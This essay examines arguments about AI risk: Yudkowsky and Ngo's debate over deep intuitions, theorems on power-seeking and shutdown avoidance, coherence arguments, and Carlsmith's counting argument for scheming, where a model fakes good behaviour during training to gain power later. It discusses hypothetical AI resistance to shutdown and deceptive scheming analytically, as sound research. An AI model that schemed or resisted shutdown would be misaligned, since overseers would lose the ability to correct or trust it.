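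People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes his examples. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she soon finds out whether it rained. An emergency room physician also knows a great deal, but may never hear how patients got on after they left. Kahneman and Klein retell a worse case of Hogarth's, in which an early 20th-century physician had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

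### Who has had feedback about AI?

"Good intuitions about AI" could mean several things, and the two conditions give different answers for each.

People who train models could well develop real skill at predicting the results, because they see those results within days or weeks and can go through this many times in a career. For example, a developer might add thousands of sample answers in which a model admits that it doesn't know something, then see whether the model becomes more honest or just refuses to answer more often. One could test whether developers have this skill by asking them to write down what they expect before each training run. The skill is likely to be uneven, since an engineer who has only looked at scores on mathematics problems has had no practice at predicting whether a model will flatter its users. It may also fail when training methods change. Kahneman and Klein mention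 firefighters in a skyscraper where the steel had unexpectedly lost its heat shielding, which their experience of other fires hadn't prepared them for.

Reliable intuitions about the speed of AI progress are harder to develop. Someone who predicts next month's test scores gets a dozen results a year, but someone who predicts what AI will do in ten years waits ten years for one result, and by then the methods have changed. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and attribute this more to the task than to the experts.

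Yudkowsky has thought about AI progress for longer than almost anyone, and he has been frank about his misses. In late 2021 he held a series of written conversations with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. In the second, they discussed the board game Go, at which a program beat one of the best human players in 2016. Yudkowsky said that nothing in principle had prevented him from seeing this coming in 2014, but he hadn't, and he didn't recall anyone else who had. He had also missed that companies could make rapid progress just by using far more computing power. When they talked again, Ngo asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of anything in particular, and said his model of the future didn't imply that he should know. He did say that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein now looked a little wider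 to him, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the best players in the world. His intuition improved with feedback, but this sort of feedback comes years apart.

Yudkowsky has also avoided naming dates. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted a passage in which he declines to turn his intuitions about timing into probabilities, for fear that the numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions". The reader thought specific, checkable predictions do more good than harm. The example of the nurses gives Yudkowsky some support, since they knew more than they could put into words. But a blood test eventually showed whether a nurse was right. Yudkowsky has given himself few chances to test his sense of timing, such as his bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

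Nobody has had feedback on whether a system beyond human ability would seek power, because nobody has dealt with a system that exceeds people across the board. People's intuitions about AI probably come from a lifetime of practice with other people, animals and machines. Kahneman and Klein describe how people can answer an easier question than the one they were asked without noticing. When people are told that a student called Julie could read fluently at four and are asked to guess her university grades, most think of grades about as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only loosely related. Someone who is asked what a superintelligence would want may likewise be answering a question about what a very clever person would want, or about how their laptop behaves.

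Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that feedback from weaker AI systems would mislead people about more capable ones. A safety method may work well while an AI is less capable than its makers and fail only once it is more capable, when nobody can correct the mistake. If so, the environment is wicked in Hogarth's sense, and sceptics who worry less because chatbots behave well are drawing the wrong conclusion. But Yudkowsky hasn't had the right feedback either, so his argument lowers the value of everybody's intuitions about AI more capable than its makers, including his own. Those intuitions could still be correct, but holding them strongly doesn't make them evidence.

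### Deep and shallow knowledge

Yudkowsky would say he is relying on something better than a hunch. Kahneman and Klein allow for exceptional people. Fischer and Kasparov, for example, saw patterns in chess that other grandmasters missed, although weaker players could tell the two were right once someone led them through the position. Yudkowsky claims to see a pattern in how intelligence works that most people in the field miss.

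Yudkowsky opened his first conversation with Ngo by saying that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is "really actually quite extremely difficult". People keep suggesting an AI that does something useful without doing something dangerous, he thinks, because they don't see what the two have in common.

One such suggestion is an AI that only writes plans, which people read and then carry out if they like them. This AI could still be dangerous, even though it never acts itself, because of how developers would have to train it. If they reward plans for seeming likely to succeed, they may get effective plans that no decent person would carry out. If they reward plans that readers approve of, they may get plans that manipulate readers into acting for the AI. The plans are useful and dangerous for the same reason, which is that the AI searches for whatever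 brings about a result. Someone who accepts this can reject the suggestion, and many variations on it, without looking at any code.

He compares his position to that of a physicist faced with a perpetual motion machine. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, inventors of such machines tend to respond to detailed criticism by tweaking the design, such as by replacing a gear that a critic found faulty. A physicist who knows that energy is conserved can reject the machine and all its successors without finding the faulty gear.

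Not everyone thought Yudkowsky's reasoning was this deep. He had said that a pure planner is only one line of code away from a dangerous agent. A reader answered that a loaded gun is only one trigger pull away from killing someone, but a person who knows how guns work can say which ways of handling one are deadly and why. The reader found other arguments for the same conclusion more persuasive because they described a specific way training could go wrong.

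The researcher Adam Shimi read through thirteen years of Yudkowsky's writing to work out what Yudkowsky means by deep knowledge. On Shimi's account, shallow knowledge is knowing a pattern without knowing what produces it. Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of past trends for this reason, and later gave an example from economics. For a time, higher inflation in the United States went with lower unemployment. When the Federal Reserve tried to use this by letting inflation rise, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the relationship shifted. Economists had known the pattern but hadn't understood its causes well enough to predict when it would break.

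Shimi reconstructs deep knowledge as a compressed causal explanation of which kinds of hypothesis turn out to be right. It is compressed in that a few principles are enough to rederive most of what people already know, without special additions for awkward cases. Such principles limit what can happen but usually don't pick out one outcome, so they are much better for showing that a plan will fail than for predicting what will happen instead. For example, a physicist can be certain that a machine will eventually stop but not know when.

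This kind of knowledge could matter a great deal before any experiment. If a scientific question has a million possible answers, all equally likely at first, raising one of them to a 10% probability takes about 17 doublings of its odds. Raising it from there to 80% takes only about five more. A scientist who reasonably gives the right answer a 10% chance has therefore already made about three-quarters of the doublings needed to reach 80%, and Yudkowsky thinks that people who repeatedly guess right must have some way of doing it. But the arithmetic can't show whether the scientist's confidence is reasonable, since someone can also arrive at 10%, or 95%, by making a mistake.

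### Ngo's demand for predictions

Ngo was willing to believe that Yudkowsky had found something powerful, but doubted that it justified so much confidence. He pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky had put great weight on AI that improves itself, and that AI had then become impressive without much self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been about what happens once an AI is capable enough, and that nothing had refuted it. He said that other things were also true and had happened first, and described this as a correct argument about the wrong subject.

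Ngo answered that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant. If that assumption is counted as part of the argument, an argument that was correct but about the wrong subject becomes incorrect. "Sure," Yudkowsky said, adding that the lesson was to state such assumptions aloud. The concession was substantial because his case about power-seeking needs the same assumption. He had already said that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in a similar way.

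They then turned to expected utility theory, the mathematical form of Yudkowsky's deep pattern. An agent that follows it scores each action by how much it wants each possible outcome, weighted by how likely the action is to produce that outcome, and picks the action with the highest total. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He said that deep theories tend to offer insights in unexpected areas, and that people have often overestimated how strongly existing evidence supports a theory that fits it beautifully. He thought making predictions that could turn out false was more or less the only reliable protection against this mistake.

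Yudkowsky thought that Ngo was overlooking the obvious evidence. When people choose, they combine how much they want each outcome with how likely they think it is. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, he looks for another. Humans evolved to survive on the savanna and ended up going to the moon. Yudkowsky compared Ngo to someone who hears that evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex and complains that everybody already knew that. He argued that natural selection and humans were the only two large examples of general intelligence at work, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would be using some unstated theory instead.

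In a follow-up in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same sort of thing. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune, though only long after he published it, but nobody waits for a comparable discovery before using probability theory. Ngo had already offered an example in conversation, the central limit theorem, from which one can predict that averages of many independent random quantities will tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim every successful algorithm that uses expected utility, which struck him as too easy.

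Both men had a point. A theorem about probability doesn't need an experiment to be true, but an experiment may well show that someone has applied it to the wrong thing. Ngo's doubts were about applying it to future AI.

John Wentworth, another participant in the wider discussion, tried to give Ngo the kind of prediction he wanted. Bacteria need several resources, including energy, amino acids and the fats in their membranes. If expected utility theory describes bacteria, they shouldn't waste these resources, and where they seem to, biologists should discover that the apparent waste has a use they hadn't understood. Wentworth said that looking for such a use and finding none would count heavily against the theory. His prediction was made in advance and could turn out to be false. Even if it proved correct, it would be far from showing that capable AI systems resist human control.

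Yudkowsky did not claim the certainty of physics. He told Ngo that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would just say that the plan was a perpetual motion machine and there would be no debate. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who works out roughly which way is north and walks that way, less confidently than if he had a map. He also pointed to superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, who do well on murky political questions, often without any clear theory. But Yudkowsky's forecasts about superintelligence lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require and that superforecasters get.

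Yudkowsky also sounds more confident in his estimates than someone with only a rough sense of north usually would, despite his modesty. When Ngo asked how likely it was that some unexpected development would save humanity, Yudkowsky put the chance below 10%, though he said that much of his pessimism came from how badly prepared people were to use such a development.

### "Trust me"

Ngo sometimes couldn't get at Yudkowsky's reasons. Yudkowsky told him that fully grasping the idea of utility would take homework exercises, and that he didn't know how to set them. One reader complained that the wall of text amounted to "Trust me", and imagined Einstein announcing the conclusions of special relativity but refusing to show how he reached them, saying nobody could follow without doing the homework. Even if this were true, his listeners could raise their confidence only a little, because they would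 be relying on his reputation.

Shimi had felt the same frustration, which was partly why he did all that rereading. He came away convinced that Yudkowsky was sincere and had been trying to explain the idea for years. He also thought outsiders could partly check the idea by finding out which successful hypotheses the deep principle is supposed to compress, trying to rederive them from it, and seeing whether it rules out anything substantial in other fields. This test is reasonable, but it takes a lot of work, and completed examples are hard to find.

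Some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought the demand for a track record was a shortcut. If the case for a theory is strong enough, they argued, a critic has to find where it doesn't fit AI and show that the conclusion fails there. Ngo replied that people have also built grand theories connecting AGI to capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution. Most of these, he said, are flexible enough to accommodate nearly any outcome, and nobody has time to refute them all on their own terms. He didn't mind if Yudkowsky trusted his own intuitions, but he was asking what people who can't acquire those intuitions should believe.

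Ngo is right about outsiders. Weaker chess players can follow Kasparov's idea once he has shown them the moves, and if they still don't see it, they can watch him win. Yudkowsky's readers have had a lot of explanation, some of it persuasive, but they have seen no comparable demonstration that he is right on the question that matters most.

### Einstein and Mercury

Einstein was Yudkowsky's own example of how far deep knowledge can take someone. In his 2008 essay *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein had almost no experimental data to guide him to general relativity, his theory of gravity. The exception was the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used this only at the end. Otherwise, Einstein worked from a sense of what physical laws look like. He began special relativity,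 for example, with the idea that someone in a closed room shouldn't be able to tell how fast the room is moving. In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein reasoned this way for years without making a mistake that he needed new evidence to correct.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrected the story in a comment on the essay. As a later reader summarises it, Einstein spent more than a year on a wrong approach and abandoned it partly because he couldn't make his calculations fit Mercury's orbit. Before 1915 he had also publicly made a wrong prediction of how much the sun's gravity bends starlight, and astronomers would have contradicted it if they had managed the measurements they were planning.

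Shimi thought that the correction didn't undermine the main point. Einstein got close enough that he needed only a couple of numbers to correct his equations, so he must have ruled out nearly all of the enormous number of alternatives by reasoning. That seems true. But the same kind of reasoning had earlier led him to a wrong theory, and he found out by checking it against Mercury's orbit. Physicists can also rule out many theories from everyday observation, such as any theory of gravity that implies apples fall upwards. Someone reasoning about superintelligence has no measurement like Mercury's orbit to check against and few everyday observations that would expose a mistake.

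### What would make it like thermodynamics?

Conservation of energy follows from the fact that the laws of physics stay the same over time, so it applies to every machine, and an inventor can't get around it with a clever design. Engineers can also measure the energy that goes in and comes out. If an engine seems to produce more energy than it takes in, physicists look for a hidden source of power and have very good reason to expect one.

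For the comparison to hold, something similar would have to be true of every mind capable of a sufficiently hard task. Yudkowsky's standard example is to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells and put them on a plate. The comparison requires that any system able to do this choose actions for their effects, which is plausible, since a system that ignored effects would be unlikely to succeed. The system would also have to choose this way about things beyond the strawberries, such as protecting itself from being switched off. And developers would have to be unable to add anything that kept the system in check, such as respect for people's wishes, without ruining its ability to do the task.

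The last two conditions are much more doubtful. Thorstad's point that a machine can have several goals at once applies to both. One reader of the conversations also noted that some capable people are happy to help others and accept correction, and don't seem to be pursuing any grand aim. If a law of minds worked like the conservation of energy, such people shouldn't be exceptions to it. Yudkowsky answers such objections by saying that humans get things done only to the extent that something in them works like a search for outcomes. Even if he is right, this supports the claim that capable minds choose actions for their effects, which the reader hadn't denied.

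Yudkowsky's claim is about which machines people will find first with the methods they have, not about whether a safe mind is possible. He told Ngo that people could build almost any kind of mind on purpose if they knew how, perhaps with the help of a textbook from the future. Even that textbook wouldn't help them build a perpetual motion machine. He allowed that there might be a safe way to make the strawberries, but he expected someone to find a dangerous way first. In Shah's (2022) summary, the simplest way to get plans powerful enough to change the world is to build something that searches for outcomes, so people will build that first. This claim could be true even though no law of minds forbids the alternative, but it depends on facts about the available methods, which one can't learn by thinking about minds in general.

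Sceptics have used the same comparison. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) imagines the carmakers of the 1920s investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and asks whether the billions now going into superintelligence are the modern equivalent. The reason it suggests is the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never decreases. Physics does limit what any computer can do with a given amount of energy. But human brains work within those limits on about as much power as a dim light bulb, and the second law doesn't imply that they are close to the best that any physical system could do.

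## What happens when the intuition is turned into mathematics?

Conservation of energy is persuasive partly because physicists can state it exactly and work out what it depends on. Several researchers have tried to do the same for the intuition that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown. They proved theorems, but these depend on assumptions about the AI's goals.

### From drives to instrumental convergence

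People tend to assume that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain drives, or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One was to clarify their own goals. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), a transcript of his talk on the subject, gives the example of people wanting a chess program to play checkers as well. The program has to decide how much each game matters. It can record its answer in a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

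In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, nobody can work out what a superintelligence will want from its intelligence alone. Bostrom thought instrumental convergence still made some of its means predictable. It would probably try to survive, keep its goals unchanged, improve its own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources.

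Goertzel objected that many agents won't necessarily pursue an aim just because it is useful, and philosophers have since made the same objection. J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he would rather have the time. Thorstad writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Most people want money, but the risk argument depends on agents seeking permanent control over humanity, which almost nobody does.

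Bostrom's "wide range" of goals is also vague. Nobody can say whether most goals favour staying on without first deciding how to count goals.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a bit like a board game with a finite number of squares, or states, and rules for moving between them. Each state gives the agent a certain reward while the agent is in it, and the best strategy collects the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues leave the rewards unspecified and ask what the best strategy looks like for most of the possible ways to assign them.

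A small example shows the main idea. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters an off state and stays there permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a hallway with doors to a kitchen, a library and a workshop, and it has to choose one room and stay there permanently. The robot is patient, so it cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up.

Suppose the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from any single continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability and no end state has an advantage, so each has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. The robot goes left only if the off state has the highest reward, so it goes right with probability 3/4. With n rooms instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine rooms and 99% for ninety-nine.

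The robot usually avoids the off state because it is only one of four possible end states and the best one is usually among the other three, not because the robot wishes to survive. It avoids the kitchen just as often. Going left to the off state means giving up the three rooms, and going into the kitchen means giving up the other two rooms and the off state. The calculation treats all four end states the same way, but the off state matters to us because we might want the robot to choose it.

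The general theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 9 in 6 of these, and the robot goes right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean most of the ways to arrange a given set of rewards among the states.

Their proof pairs up the arrangements. If an arrangement makes the off state best, swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen produces an arrangement that makes the kitchen best. Every arrangement that favours going left therefore has its own partner that favours going right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as left. The same argument works on much larger boards if the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, subject to some conditions on how the two sides connect.

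One example is Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Suppose the "game over" screen is a state the player can never leave. For most ways of assigning rewards to the states of the game, a patient player does best by not dying straight away. Very few of those assignments resemble Pac-Man's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is an average over possible rewards:

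POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, and the formula subtracts it because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. So going right gives the robot more power in this sense, and is also usually its best move.

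### Rewards that somebody chose

Now suppose that the robot's developers want it to switch off when someone asks, and reward it for doing so in training. We can represent this by adding a bonus, b, to the off state's reward. Before the bonus, the reward for the off state and for each of the three rooms is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If b is 1, the off state has a higher reward than any room, so the robot always goes left and no longer tends to avoid shutdown, even though the board is the same.

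A smaller bonus weakens the tendency. For b between 0 and 1, the off state is best with probability b + (1 − b⁴)/4. The first term is the chance that the off state's reward exceeds 1, the most any room can give, and the second is the chance that it is lower but still beats all three rooms. With a bonus of 0.25, the robot is about equally likely to go left or right. With a bonus of 0.5, it goes right only 27% of the time.

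Adding rooms doesn't bring the original result back. With a million rooms, a bonus of 0.5 still makes the off state best at least half the time, compared with about one time in a million without the bonus.

Training could also have the opposite effect. If developers reward only finished work, and the robot can finish work in the rooms but not while it is off, it will go right every time, even if there is only one room.

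The figure of 3/4 therefore depends on a symmetry assumption, that swapping the rewards between end states makes an arrangement neither more nor less likely. Drawing all four rewards independently from one distribution guarantees this. The general theorem doesn't need the draw, but it counts arrangements and gives each one equal weight. The count holds even for the robot with a bonus of 1, because that bonus could go to any of the four end states, and in three of those cases the robot goes right. But the developers put the bonus on the off state because they wanted a robot that switches off, so we can learn little about this robot from the other three cases.

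Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking. They could be right, but this claim is about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

The theorem also covers agents that, like the robot, already follow the best strategy for their rewards. A trained network may be different, because one rewarded for obeying shutdown requests may not have learned to value obedience, as in the contraception story. Some concerned researchers make a separate counting argument about the hidden goals that could fit the same training. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold for learned strategies, but they left it to others to show this.

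### What counts as one state?

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the off state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. He calls it Dreamland, and each state in it is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. If the robot had nine off states and three rooms, one of the off states would be best with probability 9/12.

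A clever robot would presumably see that the nine ways of being off are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but thinks it undermines the original argument, because the number of states is then a poor guide to what the agent wants. If the robot were fooled by Dreamland, its developers could easily solve the shutdown problem.

A defender can answer that an active machine can bring about more outcomes than an inactive one, however those outcomes are labelled. That seems right, but the extra outcomes give a machine a reason to stay active only if its goal distinguishes between them, and the goal of doing one small job and then stopping may not.

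### Which of Bostrom's aims survive?

Gallow concedes a lot to Bostrom by imagining a superintelligence called Sia who has desires and acts rationally on them. He supposes that her desires are picked at random from all the possible ones, and asks whether we could then predict anything about her choices. If she has n options, he calls an option convergent when the probability that she picks it is above 1/n, even if she still probably won't pick it.

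Only one of Bostrom's five aims meets even this low standard, because Sia has some tendency to preserve her desires. Gallow finds no general tendency to choose survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Resources can help with many goals, but an agent has to spend time and take risks to get them. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to invent something would make you wait longer.

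Gallow also finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later. A small case shows how the bias against chance can arise. Suppose she can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D. How much she wants each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The value of the coin flip is the average of two of these numbers, so it tends to fall near the middle, and the flip is her best option only about 29% of the time, instead of a third.

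The two biases can conflict when she has an opportunity to seize power. More plans begin with seizing power because it gives her more choices later, but those plans also leave more to chance. In a comment on a draft of his paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Even the aim that survived is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality, or taking suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper replied that developers will probably build AIs that judge the whole future by their present values, since humans roughly do the same. Such an AI would have a reason to resist a change of values, one that an AI judging each moment by its values at that moment wouldn't have. So this disagreement,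 too, depends partly on what people will build.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney thinks the original idea is right in an important respect. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he also starts from an agent with random goals, but he makes few assumptions about how those goals are distributed. He requires symmetry between outcomes, so that a random agent is no more likely to want one than another. He defines a position as giving an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for what happens.

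If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and something else, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also improves on the second in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some loss or risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can usually, just by doing nothing, get whatever would have happened without it, and it has other options as well.

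Most real choices open some options and close others, which makes power much harder to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will prefer the first position. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can avoid this problem and still predict what agents with random goals will choose.

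Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can't do better. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would therefore want this position if it could reach it easily and safely. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. This makes the argument more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of controlling almost everything than that of an AI that has to live among many powerful rivals. With such rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out things that some agents might want, such as a quiet life. Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky is relevant here, since Hanson doubted that a single AI would ever get so far ahead of everyone else.

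Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that power always comes at somebody else's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He also allows that an AI might simply dislike seeking power. If we know nothing about its goals, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, but developers who train against power-seeking are trying to make the dislike more likely.

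Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. I think most sceptics would agree, but would deny that random goals are the right place to start.

### The coherence argument

Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney all assume that the agent maximises something. People have used a separate argument, about coherence, to show that capable AI systems would do so.

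It begins with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. The theorem has four assumptions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
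- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if one can represent it as maximising expected utility, as in the theory Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over.

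Money pumps are supposed to provide a reason to satisfy the axioms, which the theorem itself does not. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. After three swaps she has her original drink and three fewer pennies. The coherence argument is that an advanced AI would not keep losing things it values in this way, so it would end up maximising expected utility. On this argument, it would therefore be goal-directed, want power and resist shutdown.

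In his 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah argued against the step from maximising utility to being goal-directed. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, as both the post and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explain.

A machine that only spins on the spot maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it spun as it did and 0 to every other history. Yet the machine has no plans involving people. So even if capable AI systems maximise expected utility, it doesn't follow that they will want power or care about shutdown.

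A defender can rule out such functions by requiring utility to depend only on the world's final state, not on how it got there. The spinning machine's behavior is then harder to explain as maximizing utility, since it may be passing up chances to reach a state with higher utility. This makes the argument much stronger, but only by adding the premise that the machine has preferences about the state of the world, which is a large part of what the argument was meant to establish.

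In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker conclusion that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directedness without guaranteeing it. This is plausible for a system that already has preferences about outcomes, because inconsistent preferences make it lose things it wants, but less plausible for the spinning machine, which loses nothing it cares about.

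In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputed an earlier step. People in AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing something worse than it could have had. He examined these theorems and found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't involve losing money. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on further assumptions that may be false.

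Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. Many people would still have no preference, so they have what he calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent a gap, because if it assigns the two options different numbers, you prefer one of them, and if it assigns them the same number, an extra dollar makes you prefer the egg.

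In the usual money pump for gaps, someone offers to swap your egg for the album, and then to swap the album for an egg slightly less valuable than the first. You might accept both offers, since neither goes against your preferences, and end up with a worse egg. Thornley's solution is never to choose something you like less than an option you have already turned down. You could still take the album, but you would then refuse the less valuable egg. This policy never makes you act against a preference, and it protects you from every money pump of this type. An advanced AI could follow it too. If the AI had a similar gap between finishing its task and shutting down, a small gain on either side might not lead it to interfere with the switch.

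Some readers objected to Thornley's title, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does connect sensible-looking conditions on preferences with maximising utility. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness, and against other ways of arguing for it. It is also unclear how much the gaps would matter in practice. Someone who has given up the egg for the album will then refuse anything worse than the egg, much as if she had preferred the album all along. After many such choices, an agent that started with gaps may behave a lot like one without them. But this depends on which choices the agent faces, so it doesn't show that every capable agent must maximise expected utility.

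Shah's and Thornley's objections are compatible. Shah can find a utility function for any behaviour by scoring whole histories of behaviour. Thornley describes sensible agents whose preferences between the outcomes on offer fit no utility function. The instrumental convergence argument depends on preferences about outcomes, so Shah's functions don't answer Thornley's objection.

### The premise left to intuition

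The mathematics supports a conditional version of the original intuition. If an agent maximises expected utility over outcomes, and we have no reason to think it wants one outcome more than another, it will tend to keep its options open and will find nearly absolute power attractive. The theorems make it easier to see that the argument for AI risk depends mostly on the condition about what the agent wants, which is a claim about how people build AI. Before the theorems, someone could believe the conditional claim and think the argument was nearly complete.

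Omohundro's definition had left room for this, because his drives were present "unless explicitly counteracted", and putting a bonus on the off state is one way to counteract a drive. A concerned person who applies the theorems to real systems is assuming that developers won't reliably do this, or that the bonus they put into training won't become something the system values. A sceptic who sets the theorems aside is assuming that developers will mostly succeed. Neither assumption follows from the mathematics, and Gallow concludes that finding the real dangers will take less speculation and more careful empirical work.

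## What does knowing how AI systems are trained add?

The theorems on power-seeking leave out training, which is the part builders know best. People have already had to rewrite one well-known argument for AI risk because of facts about training, so that argument is a good test of how much such facts can settle.

### The counting argument

The argument is about scheming, which in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Job candidates do something similar when they feign enthusiasm for a company's product to get hired.

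Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. If the model collects them sincerely, its goal must be gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any goal, as long as it cares about the distant future. If its goal is as many paperclips as possible over all time, it has a reason to collect coins for now, so that its developers leave that goal alone and eventually give it more freedom. The same is true if its goal is staples or happiness. Far more goals would therefore lead a model to fake good behaviour than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

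Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives this argument some weight but doesn't trust its last step. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, but factories make cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Similarly, Bob may eat Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

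Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a huge imbalance. He supposes, for illustration, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every sincere one. If each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 such steps would cancel the imbalance, and he understands that a very large model may go through more than a million. Training would have this effect only if something in it favours sincerity. He is also unsure that scheming would work, because training might keep changing the schemer's goal even while it cooperated.

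He is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls "unprincipled and informal". Since so many goals could lead to scheming, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good reason why training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation, and has gone through standard training on long real-world tasks.

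### Why networks don't just memorise

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, like a pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's exam. With enough adjustable numbers, there are infinitely many curves that pass through the same ten points on a graph and swing wildly between them. Before deep learning became widespread, many researchers assumed that a network with more weights than training examples would overfit.

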